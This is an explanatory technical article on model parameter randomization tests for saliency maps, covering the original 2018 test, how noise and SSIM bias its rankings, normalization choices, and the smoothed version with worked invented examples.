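# Revised parameter randomization tests for saliency maps: smoothed, efficient and bottom-up versions

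## Saliency maps and the original randomization test

A saliency map is an image that shows which parts of an input mattered to a neural network's output, according to an attribution method. The method gives each input feature (each pixel, when the input is a picture) a score for its part in the output. Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Nobody knows what the correct map would be, so researchers judge the methods indirectly, by properties that a good map ought to have.

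One such property is that the map depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed checking this with the model parameter randomization test (MPRT), which replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers to see whether the map changes. The test became a common check on attribution methods. Later researchers found that it favours noisy maps and that its usual procedure preserves much of the network's behaviour. Their revisions include a smoothed test (sMPRT), an efficient test (eMPRT) and a different order for randomizing the layers.

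### Networks and attribution methods

A feed-forward network with L layers computes f(x) = fᴸ(…f²(f¹(x))…), where x is the input and each later layer takes the previous layer's output. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights learned in training, then applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer of an image classifier produces a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. By convention the input is at the bottom and the output at the top, so randomization that starts at the output is "top-down".

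Many attribution methods start from the gradient, the derivative of one class score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave the reasoning in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. If the score were a linear function w·x + b, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. The Gradient method uses these values with their signs. Saliency, the version that Simonyan and colleagues used, takes absolute values and, in a colour image, keeps the largest of the three channels at each pixel.

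A gradient describes only small changes. Where the network's response has levelled off, it can be close to zero even for a feature that matters a great deal. Input × Gradient, which multiplies each gradient entry by the value of its pixel, is a cheap response to this problem. Integrated Gradients is a more thorough one. It takes a baseline x′, often a black image, averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

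IG(x) = (x − x′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x dα

The pixel scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in output between the input and the baseline. GradientSHAP replaces the single fixed baseline with random ones. In the version described in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), the method repeatedly samples a baseline and a random point on the line between it and the input, then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between input and baseline. The map is the average of these products.

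SmoothGrad addresses a different problem, which is that gradient maps look grainy. It adds random noise to the input, computes a map, repeats this N times and averages the results. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose outputs are small grids ("feature maps") that each respond to some visual pattern. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. It then enlarges the resulting coarse map to the size of the image.

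These methods all use the true gradient, and researchers call them gradient-based. The other family modifies backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient layer by layer from the top of the network to the bottom. At each ReLU, ordinary backpropagation passes a value down only if the unit was active in the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation also discards all negative values. Its maps are clean and show sharp outlines of objects. Guided GradCAM multiplies this map pixel by pixel with the GradCAM map.

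Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes down relevance instead of a gradient. It starts with the class score and divides it among the units in each lower layer in proportion to their contributions. If unit i contributed zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j in the layer above, unit i receives the fraction zᵢⱼ / Σₖzₖⱼ of j's relevance. LRP-epsilon adds a small constant to the denominator because the division is unstable when the sum is close to zero. LRP-z+ counts only positive contributions.

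LRP-epsilon and LRP-z+ belong to different families, despite their shared name. In a bias-free network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the basic rule behind LRP-epsilon gives the same map as Input × Gradient. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) therefore classifies that rule as gradient-based and LRP-z+ as a modified rule.

Most of these methods also have settings. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) introduced the smoothed and efficient tests in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and tried them on ten methods. They ran SmoothGrad with 20 noisy copies, Integrated Gradients with 20 steps and a baseline of zero, and GradientSHAP with only five samples. They kept the signs of the scores for most methods but took absolute values for Saliency and SmoothGrad.

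### How the test works

Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a function of two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient explanation is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. A deep network's weights hold what it has learned from its training data, so a map meant to help someone debug the network should change when those weights are replaced with random values.

The test should detect saliency methods that behave like an edge detector. An edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph without using a model, so its output is the same whether a network is trained or untrained. Adebayo and colleagues put edge-detector images next to saliency maps and found some of the maps strikingly similar. Looking at a map is therefore a poor way to find out whether it depends on the network.

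The main form of the test runs as follows.

1. Compute the map of the trained network for one input and one class.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers.
3. Recompute the map for the same input and the same class.
4. Measure how similar the new map is to the original one.
5. Randomize the next layer down as well, leaving the layers above it random, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until no learned weights remain.
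6. Average over many inputs and plot the similarity against the number of randomized layers.

Step 4 usually uses the structural similarity index (SSIM) or Spearman's rank correlation. SSIM compares two images patch by patch, and is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Rank correlation sorts the pixels in each map by score and compares the two orders. It can use the signed scores or their absolute values, and this choice turned out to affect the results. To find a baseline for unrelated maps, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. On average, every measure they used was within 0.002 of zero.

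The procedure above is cumulative ("cascading" in the 2018 paper). At each step, all layers from the output down to the current one are random. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained. The cumulative curve shows the effect of removing learned weights from the top down, ending with full randomization. The one-layer version isolates how much a map depends on each layer. The two versions gave corresponding results in the 2018 paper.

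### The 2018 results

In their largest experiment, Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 blocks. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). Gradient and GradCAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. An example in the appendix used a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

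Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient gave mixed results. In their maps of a bird photograph, the bird was still visible after several blocks were randomized, and SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values also indicated similarity to the original maps. However, the rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The two-input function shows how both can be true. Suppose the input is (10, 1) and the weights change from (3, −1) to (−0.5, 2). The gradient equals the weights, so the second feature now has the larger score instead of the first. Input × Gradient changes from (30, −1) to (−5, 2). Both signs flip, but the first feature's score is still larger in magnitude because its input value is large and doesn't depend on the weights. Images of digits on a black background are an extreme case, because a black pixel has the value zero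 and so scores zero under any weights.

The group's earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that, for Integrated Gradients, much of the similarity came from the input. They multiplied MNIST digits by unrelated random vectors, with no network involved, and compared the absolute values over the non-black pixels. The mean rank correlation was still 0.424. The main paper then reported signed and unsigned correlations side by side.

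The observation that Guided Backpropagation fails the test has held up better, and it extends to related methods. Sixt and colleagues tested a wider set of modified backpropagation rules, including LRP-z+, and found that all except DeepLIFT ignored the weights of the later layers. They explained why for LRP-z+, which passes relevance down through a chain of non-negative matrices. The product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can therefore change the scale of the map but hardly its pattern, even though they are the layers that distinguish a cat from a dog.

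Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, give an explanation that also covers Guided Backpropagation. They prove that in a random network with a single, sufficiently wide hidden layer, rules that filter out negative terms return approximately the input image. This would explain why the outline of the object survives randomization.

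### A check for rejecting methods, and its use for ranking them

Adebayo and colleagues offered the test as a way to rule methods out. If a method has an invariance that the task cannot tolerate, they wrote, "we can safely reject the method". They hoped the paper would be a step toward more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". They treated passing as only a minimum requirement and set no numerical threshold for it. On Inception v3, for example, GradCAM's SSIM curve stayed near the top, with the curves of the two methods that failed, but they judged its maps to be sensitive and counted it as a pass.

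Others later used the similarity curves to rank methods. Hedström and colleagues describe the original test as saying that the faster the similarity drops, the more faithful the method, where faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the model's output depends on. They attribute this rule to the 2018 paper, but it is stronger than the wording there, which requires only that the maps "differ substantially". Suppose that one method's SSIM falls to 0.3 after randomization and another's to 0.1. A pass/fail test may find that both methods depend on the weights without ranking them, whereas Hedström and colleagues' rule would rank the second method higher.

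In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept the pass/fail reading but reject the ranking. They became suspicious because the ranking conflicted with occlusion tests, which cover the highest-scoring regions of an image and measure how far the model's prediction falls. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat Gradient, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients in the occlusion tests, whereas the randomization test had put Guided Backpropagation below all three. Binder and colleagues admit that occlusion tests have flaws too, since a partly covered image is unlike anything in the training data, but a disagreement this large still needs an explanation.

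Recent papers still use the test both as a pass/fail check and to compare methods. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on a new saliency method named SEAMS, uses it as a pass/fail check. On 100 ImageNet images, it reports a correlation of 0.278 between the maps of a trained and a fully randomized network, and almost no overlap between the regions they select. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes the last three feed-forward layers of the classifier VGG16 and uses the similarity scores to compare the sensitivity of several methods. After randomization, SplitLRP's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with its original maps. The paper cites the known problems of top-down randomization and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic.

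Critics have also traced some of the 2018 results to the handling of signs (Sundararajan and Taly) and to the choice of task. On the choice of task, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built tasks on which Guided Backpropagation passes, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text, in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*.

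The revised tests address three other faults, which do the most harm when the scores are used as a ranking. The first is noise in the maps. In deep ReLU networks, gradients tend to vary like noise between nearby inputs (gradient shattering), and a noisy map will look different after randomization even if little of the difference reflects what the network had learned. The second is the order in which the layers are randomized. When randomization starts at the top, the lower layers still work as trained, and features that were strongly active there tend to keep dominating the output. A faithful map should then keep some of its old pattern, but this lowers its ranking. The third is the similarity measure. SSIM and rank correlation detect that two maps differ but not why, so a map of random numbers, which depends on neither the model nor the image, gets close to the best possible score.

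## Why noisy maps score well

Noise lowers SSIM and rank correlation just as a real change in a saliency map does. This problem affects gradient-based maps most.

### Gradient shattering

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied networks that take one number and return another, so they could plot the gradient as a curve. Each network had random weights and 200 ReLU units in every hidden layer. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. If every unit were linear, the curve would be a flat line.

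With one hidden layer of ReLUs, the curve looked like a random walk. Each unit switches on when the input passes its threshold, which adds the unit's weight to the derivative. Few units switch on between two neighbouring inputs, so the derivatives at those inputs are similar. With 24 layers, the curve looked like white noise, and the derivative at one input hardly helped predict the derivative at the next.

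Balduzzi and colleagues also worked out how quickly the resemblance disappears. The gradient is a sum over the paths through the network whose units are all active, and each path contributes the product of its weights. When the weights are random, different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only to the extent that both inputs activate the same paths. The proof assumes that each input activates half the units in every layer and that a quarter of the units are active for both. Half of one input's active units in each layer are therefore also active for the other, so the correlation after L layers is (1/2)ᴸ, which is about 0.001 for ten layers. Two almost identical images would share more active units, so their gradients should stay similar through more layers, but the 24-layer curve shows that gradients can lose their resemblance even for closely spaced inputs.

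Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, greatly slow the loss of correlation. In residual networks (ResNets), which use these connections, the correlation falls roughly as one over the square root of the depth if activations are also rescaled by batch normalization. For a 100-layer ResNet, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 or 0.1, depending on a scaling factor. In a plain network of that depth, the correlation would be indistinguishable from zero.

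All of this holds for networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network trains, and they left its effects during training as an open problem. Their theory therefore applies most directly to the fully randomized network in the randomization test, and less directly to the trained one.

Evidence from trained networks comes from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), who introduced the SmoothGrad method in a paper of that name. They moved an image in small steps toward a copy that looks the same to a person, and found that the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. If every pixel's derivative fluctuates like this, a map computed at one input captures each derivative at an arbitrary point in its fluctuation, so the map looks grainy. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the noise "may be due to essentially meaningless local variations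 in partial derivatives". *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad to clean up maps of training images, still calls it uncertain whether such noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limitations of the attribution method.

### The SSIM formula

Why noise lowers SSIM is easiest to see from the formula, which Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020) take apart in *Understanding SSIM*. Let A and B be patches at the same position in two images, with means μ_A and μ_B, variances σ_A² and σ_B², and covariance σ_AB. SSIM multiplies three terms:

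- luminance: (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)
- contrast: (2σ_Aσ_B + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)
- structure: (σ_AB + C₂/2) / (σ_Aσ_B + C₂/2)

The luminance term compares the average brightness of the patches, and the contrast term compares how much their pixels vary. The structure term compares their patterns. Without its constants it would be the ordinary correlation coefficient. When the three are multiplied, part of the contrast term cancels against the structure term, which leaves

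SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

The constants prevent division by zero and depend on the range of possible pixel values. For values between 0 and 1, C₁ is 0.01² = 0.0001 and C₂ is 0.03² = 0.0009. The score for a whole image is the average over all its patches. SSIM can be negative because covariance can. For example, a patch and its photographic negative can score close to −1.

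SSIM comes from research on image quality, and it behaves oddly in some ways on saliency maps. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared a black image with a very dark grey one, at about a tenth of full brightness, and got a score of almost zero. Similarly, if all the scores in a region of a saliency map changed from 0 to 0.1 after randomization, the luminance term alone would reduce the region's similarity to about 0.01.

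### The theorem about SSIM

The covariance σ_AB appears only in the second factor of the formula, and Binder and colleagues build their first theorem on this. Let A be a patch of the trained network's map and B the same patch after randomization, and treat both as random variables. Hold their means and variances fixed and suppose that the covariance is zero or positive. The expected absolute value of SSIM is then smallest when the covariance is exactly zero, and this minimum is at most

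C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

The numerator 2σ_AB + C₂ is smallest when σ_AB = 0, which gives the fraction above. The luminance term can't exceed 1 in absolute value, because 2|μ_Aμ_B| ≤ μ_A² + μ_B². Multiplying by it therefore can't raise the result above that fraction.

If both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.0009, the bound is 0.0009 / 2.0009, or about 0.00045, which is effectively zero on a scale where 1 means identical. The bound is useful only when the variances are large compared with C₂. For two nearly flat patches, each with a variance of 0.0001, it rises to 0.82 because C₂ then makes up most of the denominator.

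Random maps score so well because independent noise produces zero covariance. The theorem does not cover negative covariance, which can occur when randomization flips the signs of a map. Binder and colleagues reply that noise still gets a very small absolute SSIM in that case, even if it is no longer guaranteed to get the minimum.

Numbers in the 2018 paper already illustrate this. To check that a high similarity score means something, Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps with noise and pairs of random maps with each other. For the random pairs, SSIM averaged 0.00023 with Gaussian noise and 0.00076 with uniform noise, so unrelated maps don't get high scores by chance. But in the randomization test a low score counts in a method's favour, so pure noise does well.

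### Rank correlation and squared error

Changing the similarity measure doesn't help much. Spearman's correlation is the covariance of the pixels' ranks divided by the product of the ranks' standard deviations. If negative values are again excluded, its minimum is zero, and the pairs of random maps in the 2018 calibration scored very close to zero.

Binder and colleagues also considered the mean squared error, which measures difference instead of similarity, so a higher value counts as better. Without normalization the expected error is

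σ_A² + σ_B² + (μ_A − μ_B)² − 2σ_AB

This is largest at zero covariance too, and it has an additional flaw: it grows with the variances, so a method can do better simply by producing larger scores. To remove the effect of scale, they first divided each map by the square root of its mean squared score. The expected error then becomes

2 − 2(σ_AB + μ_Aμ_B) / √(E[A²] E[B²])

where E[A²] is the mean squared score of A. Identical maps have an error of 0. For maps with a mean of zero, the formula reduces to 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation, so unrelated maps have an error of 2.

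In experiments by Binder and colleagues on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, Gradient and Integrated Gradients had errors close to 2 after top-down randomization. The researchers call this "conspicuous" and suggest that shattering noise may be the reason. That is plausible, but a map that had lost every trace of the trained network would also have an error of about 2, so the score alone can't show which explanation is right. Moreover, one of the three networks was a ResNet, a type in which Balduzzi and colleagues found shattering to be much weaker.

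### An example with signal and noise

An invented example shows how noise can change a ranking. Suppose that every map is the sum of a signal, which reflects what the network responds to, and noise, which is unrelated to the signal and to the noise in any other map. All means are zero and the signal has a variance of 1. Two methods retain the same amount of signal after randomization, with a correlation of 0.6 between the signals before and after. They differ only in the variance of their noise, which is 4 in one method and 0.1 in the other.

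The noise increases the variance of each map but leaves the covariance between the two maps at 0.6, so the measured correlation is 0.6 / (1 + noise variance). This is 0.6 / 5 = 0.12 for the noisy method and 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55, for the clean one. SSIM gives practically the same values here because the means are zero and the constants are tiny. On a similarity curve, the noisy method would look far more sensitive to the weights, although the signal changed equally in both methods.

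Noise can even reverse the ranking. The last row of the table adds a clean method whose signal depends more strongly on the weights, with a correlation of only 0.2 between the signal before and after randomization. Its measured correlation is 0.18, so it still ranks below the noisy method.

| Invented method | Correlation of the signals | Noise variance | Measured correlation | Normalized squared error |
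|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.6 | 4 | 0.12 | 1.76 |
| Clean | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Clean, more sensitive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.64 |

We cannot recover the signal correlation from the measured correlation alone. A measured correlation of 0.12 could mean a signal correlation of 0.6 with a noise variance of 4, 0.24 with a noise variance of 1, or 0.12 with no noise. This is what Binder and colleagues mean when they write that one "cannot disentangle" the effects of randomization from the amount of noise.

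The Gradient method is deterministic, so computing the map twice on the same network gives the same map. Its "noise" is a component that changes erratically with any small disturbance, and replacing the weights is a very large disturbance. Because this component does depend on the weights, the test is right to count the change if sensitivity means any dependence at all. The case for counting it is weaker if the score is supposed to show how faithfully a map reflects what the network learned, because a reader can learn little about that from a component that changes completely between two images that look the same.

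GradientSHAP is a clearer case because it samples its baselines at random. With only a few samples, its map can differ between two runs even when the network's weights are unchanged.

### Scaling the maps before comparison

Attribution methods produce scores on very different scales, and randomization can change the scale, so maps must be normalized before they are compared using SSIM or squared error. Rank correlation doesn't require this, because multiplying all scores by a positive number leaves their order unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to lie between −1 and 1. According to Binder and colleagues, this scaling divided each score by the largest absolute score in the map.

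Dividing by the maximum score makes every normalized score depend on a single pixel. Suppose randomization doubles the most extreme pixel's score and leaves the others unchanged. Normalization then halves every other score. In a patch that doesn't contain the extreme pixel and has a mean of zero, SSIM drops from 1 to about 0.8, even though randomization changed none of the patch's original scores.

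Extreme values are also unstable from one sample to the next. Binder and colleagues cite the standard approximation for the variance of an estimated quantile, p(1 − p) / (n f²), where p is the quantile, n the number of values and f the probability density at that quantile. (Their supplement omits the square on f, which doesn't affect the argument.) The density is low in the tails, so the variance there is high. For normally distributed scores, it is about 1.6/n at the median and 88/n at the 99.9th percentile. The maximum is worse still, because its expected value rises with the number of pixels. Dividing by it therefore adds variation to the comparison that is unrelated to the weights.

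Binder and colleagues propose what this article calls second-moment normalization, the same operation that they used for the squared error. In a map of H × W pixels, each score A_hw becomes

A_hw / √((1/HW) Σ A²)

where the sum runs over all pixels. The mean squared score is then 1. Every pixel contributes to the divisor, so no single one has much influence. In a map of 224 × 224 pixels that already has a mean squared score of 1, doubling one extreme pixel from 10 to 20 changes the other scores by only 0.3%.

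Second-moment normalization measures each score's distance from zero, the score of a pixel that contributed nothing, and keeps the signs. Dividing by the standard deviation is more common, but it measures distance from the map's mean, which has no particular meaning in an attribution. Hedström and colleagues adopted second-moment normalization for their SSIM comparisons but consider it unsuitable for displaying maps, because it sets no upper or lower limit on the scores. SSIM's constants also require a known range of values, so whoever runs the test has to choose one.

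This normalization makes scores from different methods easier to compare, but it has no effect on the noise problem. Dividing a map by a positive number scales its signal and noise by the same factor, so the measured correlation stays the same. In the invented example, the noisy method would still score 0.12 and the clean one 0.55. The theorem about SSIM also holds for normalized maps.

### How far the argument reaches

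Binder and colleagues write that their theorem explains why some gradient-based methods with noisy maps get the lowest SSIM values. They expect the same effect for Input × Gradient and, to a lesser degree, for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which average out part of the noise. The theorem shows only that noise would be enough to produce such values, not that gradient methods are insensitive to the weights. The plain gradient does depend on the weights, since the gradient of a linear function is its weights. The signal in the plain gradient's maps may change a great deal or only a little.

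Independent noise can only pull a correlation toward zero, so it can make a method look more sensitive than it is but never less. It therefore can't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed so similar in the 2018 experiments. Noise casts doubt mainly on good results, and on any ranking that places a noisy method above a less noisy one. It matters less for the pass/fail reading that Binder and colleagues accept, although a map of random numbers would also pass.

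The risk is greatest when someone uses the score to tune a method. Binder and colleagues warn that choosing a method's settings by their results in the top-down test might select noisier maps. SmoothGrad is an obvious example, because using fewer noisy copies makes its maps grainier and could improve its score.

Finding out how much of a low score is due to noise requires reducing the noise and repeating the comparison. The smoothed test includes an averaging step to reduce the noise. The efficient test measures the entropy of the maps instead of comparing them with each other.

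## The smoothed test

If noise can make a map look sensitive to the weights, one remedy is to reduce the noise before comparing maps. In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) proposed doing this with SmoothGrad's averaging. They presented the smoothed test at a NeurIPS workshop, and the definition and results described here come from their extended 2024 paper.

### The procedure

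The test needs an input x, a class y and an attribution method. Its two settings are the number of copies N and the standard deviation σ of the added noise.

1. Make N noisy copies of the input, x + η₁ to x + η_N. Each pixel's noise comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ.
2. Compute the trained network's map for every copy, always for class y, and average the N maps pixel by pixel.
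3. Randomize a layer of the network.
4. Compute the randomized network's maps for the same N copies and average them in the same way.
5. Measure how similar the two averages are.
6. Randomize the next layer as well and repeat steps 4 and 5 until no learned weights remain.

If eᵢ and êᵢ are the maps of copy i before and after randomization, and ρ is the similarity measure, the score at each stage is

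ρ( (1/N) Σ eᵢ , (1/N) Σ êᵢ )

A lower score is better, as in the original test. Hedström and colleagues used SSIM for ρ, with second-moment normalization, and randomized the layers from the input upward. Averaging also works when the layers are randomized from the output downward.

The smoothed test has to average the maps before comparing them. If it compared each copy's maps separately and then averaged the N similarities, every comparison would still contain the noise. In the previous section's invented example, the noisy method's expected correlation would be 0.12 for each of the N pairs, and so also for their average.

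Hedström and colleagues treat the original test as the smoothed test with N = 1. The two are the same only if that single copy is the clean image. Otherwise, the smoothed test would compare maps of one noisy image.

### The example with 50 copies

In the invented example, every map was the sum of a signal with a variance of 1 and some unrelated noise. Averaging preserves the signal if it is the same in all N copies. It divides the variance of the noise by N if the noise is independent from copy to copy. The measured correlation then becomes

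signal correlation / (1 + noise variance / N)

With N = 50, the noisy method's noise variance falls from 4 to 0.08, which raises its measured correlation from 0.12 to about 0.56 (0.6 / 1.08). The clean method's noise variance falls from 0.1 to 0.002, which raises its correlation from 0.55 to 0.60.

| Invented method | N = 1 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
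| Clean | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Clean, more sensitive | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first two methods retain the same amount of signal after randomization, and now they also get almost the same score. The third method, whose signal changes most, moves from second place to a clear first. Two copies would be enough to put it narrowly ahead of the noisy method. Removing the rest of the noise takes many more copies, and each added copy helps less. Going from 50 to 300 copies takes six times as much computation and raises the noisy method's score by less than 0.04.

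The calculation depends heavily on the noise being independent across copies. Suppose instead that the noise in any two copies' maps has a correlation of c. The variance of the averaged noise is then

noise variance × (c + (1 − c)/N)

Even with c = 0.1, the noisy method would score only 0.41 with 50 copies instead of 0.56, and no number of copies could bring it above 0.43. Its curve would still flatten, reaching about 0.42 with 300 copies. So once the curve is flat, more copies won't help, but some noise may remain.

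One of the two assumptions holds better when σ is large, the other when it is small. If σ is very small, the copies are nearly identical and their gradients fluctuate together, so the noise is not independent. If σ is large, the copies may look so different from the original image that the network responds to them differently, which changes the signal.

A value of σ that suits the trained network may not suit the randomized one. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that randomizing the weights could make a network's function less smooth and so add noise to its gradients, depending on how the random weights are drawn. They used Xavier initialization, which sets the spread of a layer's random weights based on how many inputs and outputs the layer has. The invented example assumes equal noise before and after randomization. If the randomized network is noisier, its average will retain more noise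 than the trained network's, and the measured similarity will still be somewhat too low.

### How much noise to add

SmoothGrad defines its noise level as the standard deviation of the noise divided by the range of pixel values, σ/(x_max − x_min), so a noise level of 0.2 means that σ is 0.2 × (x_max − x_min). Hedström and colleagues give the same ratio in their main text as the heuristic they followed, but in their supplement they give the standard deviation itself as 0.2/(x_max − x_min), which divides by the range instead of multiplying by it.

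The two formulas agree for pixel values between 0 and 1, because the range is 1. But standard preprocessing for ImageNet networks subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation, which stretches the range to as much as 4.8. Multiplying by that range gives a σ of about 0.95, while dividing by it gives about 0.04. A σ of 0.04 is less than 1% of the range, so the copies would be almost indistinguishable from the original image.

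Hedström and colleagues probably meant to multiply. They say they followed SmoothGrad's heuristic, and two libraries that implement SmoothGrad, MONAI and InterpretDL, multiply the noise level by the range. The supplement also writes the setting for the SmoothGrad method as 0.1/(x_max − x_min), so the division looks like a repeated slip in notation. The paper doesn't make clear which formula the experiments used. If the code divided, the noise in different copies' maps may have been strongly correlated, and averaging would then have removed much less of it than the invented example suggests.

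### The gradient of a blurred network

For the Gradient method, the averaged map has an exact interpretation. As N grows, the average approaches the expected gradient over all noisy copies. The average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average, so

E[∇f(x + η)] = ∇E[f(x + η)] = ∇f_σ(x)

Here f is the class score and f_σ(x) is its mean over all noisy versions of x, which makes f_σ a copy of f blurred with a Gaussian kernel. *SmoothGrad* presents its averaging as this kind of smoothing, applied to gradients. *NoiseTunnel*, a software tool in Captum, also averages over noisy inputs, but works with the maps of any given attribution method.

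A function of one variable shows what blurring removes. Let f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x). The sine term never changes the output by more than 0.1, but the derivative, 1 + 5 cos(50x), swings between −4 and 6. Blurring with σ = 0.1 removes the swings almost completely and leaves the overall trend, a slope of 1. An average over 50 copies would typically be within about 0.5 of that slope. With σ = 0.01, 88% of the swing would remain however many copies the test used, because the noise is too small to cover a full cycle of the sine.

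Running the smoothed test on the Gradient method therefore amounts to running the original test on a version of SmoothGrad that keeps the signs of the scores. It shows whether the trend in the network's response depends on the weights. The smoothed score does not describe the plain gradient map that someone might use to debug a network, because that map shows the slope at a single point, with all its fluctuations.

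Hedström and colleagues raise a similar objection themselves. They write that noisiness is arguably a property of an attribution method, so removing it before the evaluation may give biased results that don't match how the method performs in actual use. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the score to choose a method, because the noise will return when they apply the method without smoothing.

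The smoothed score is more useful as a diagnostic alongside the unsmoothed one. If a method's similarity rises a lot as N increases, noise probably lowered its unsmoothed score. The original test alone can't show this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, tests an interpretable image classifier called HiT using only unsmoothed rank and Pearson correlations, and concludes from the low similarity that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Averaging the maps would help show whether noise contributed to those low values.

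#### SmoothGrad and absolute values

The smoothed test averages SmoothGrad twice. SmoothGrad adds noise to each copy of the input that the test has already made noisy, and the two variances add. With a noise level of 0.1 for SmoothGrad and 0.2 for the test, the combined level is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22. If both methods keep their signs, the test therefore evaluates Gradient on a network blurred at a level of 0.20 and SmoothGrad on one blurred at 0.22, which is hardly a difference. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that their test makes such methods harder to distinguish from the baselines they are meant to improve. They also mention NoiseGrad, which adds noise to a network's weights instead of its input.

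Another problem is that Saliency takes the absolute value of each gradient, so positive and negative noise can't cancel in the average. If a pixel's derivative is pure noise with a standard deviation of s, the average of the signed values approaches zero as N grows, but the average of the absolute values approaches about 0.8s.

For Saliency, averaging can produce a map of where the gradient fluctuates most. If those fluctuations are strongest in the same parts of the image before and after randomization, the two averages will look alike even when the maps contain no signal. A rise in Saliency's smoothed score could therefore mean either that noise had hidden a signal that survived randomization or that only the layout of the noise survived.

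### Results on ImageNet

Hedström and colleagues tried the smoothed test on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They applied seven attribution methods to pretrained versions of two classifiers, VGG-16 and the residual network ResNet-18. At each stage of bottom-up randomization, they compared the SSIM for N = 50 with the SSIM for N = 1.

The SSIM of the gradient-based methods rose, with strong increases for Saliency and SmoothGrad, while that of LRP-z+ and Guided Backpropagation barely changed. These results broadly fit the explanation that noise had been lowering the similarity of gradient-based maps, since the maps of the other two methods contain less noise to remove.

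The strong increase for SmoothGrad fits this explanation less well. Hedström and colleagues ran SmoothGrad with 20 noisy copies of its own, which should already have removed much of its noise. In the invented example, the plain noisy method would rise from 0.12 to 0.56 under the smoothed test, but a version that averages 20 copies would rise only from 0.50 to 0.60. SmoothGrad's lower noise level may have left the noise in its 20 copies strongly correlated, so that averaging them removed less of it.

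Taking absolute values could also explain the increase. Hedström and colleagues did this for Saliency and SmoothGrad, their two examples of a strong increase. Elsewhere, they list Gradient among the most affected methods. They kept the signs of Gradient's scores, so its increase is better evidence that averaging removed noise.

To choose N, they measured the area under each SSIM curve, where a smaller area means greater sensitivity to the weights. They tried N = 1, 20, 50 and 300. The areas changed steeply up to N = 50, especially for gradient-based methods, and then levelled off, with slight variations even at 300. The levelling-off point is approximate because they tested only four values. They recommend 50 as a compromise between accuracy and computing time. Smilkov and colleagues had also reported diminishing returns beyond 50 copies for SmoothGrad.

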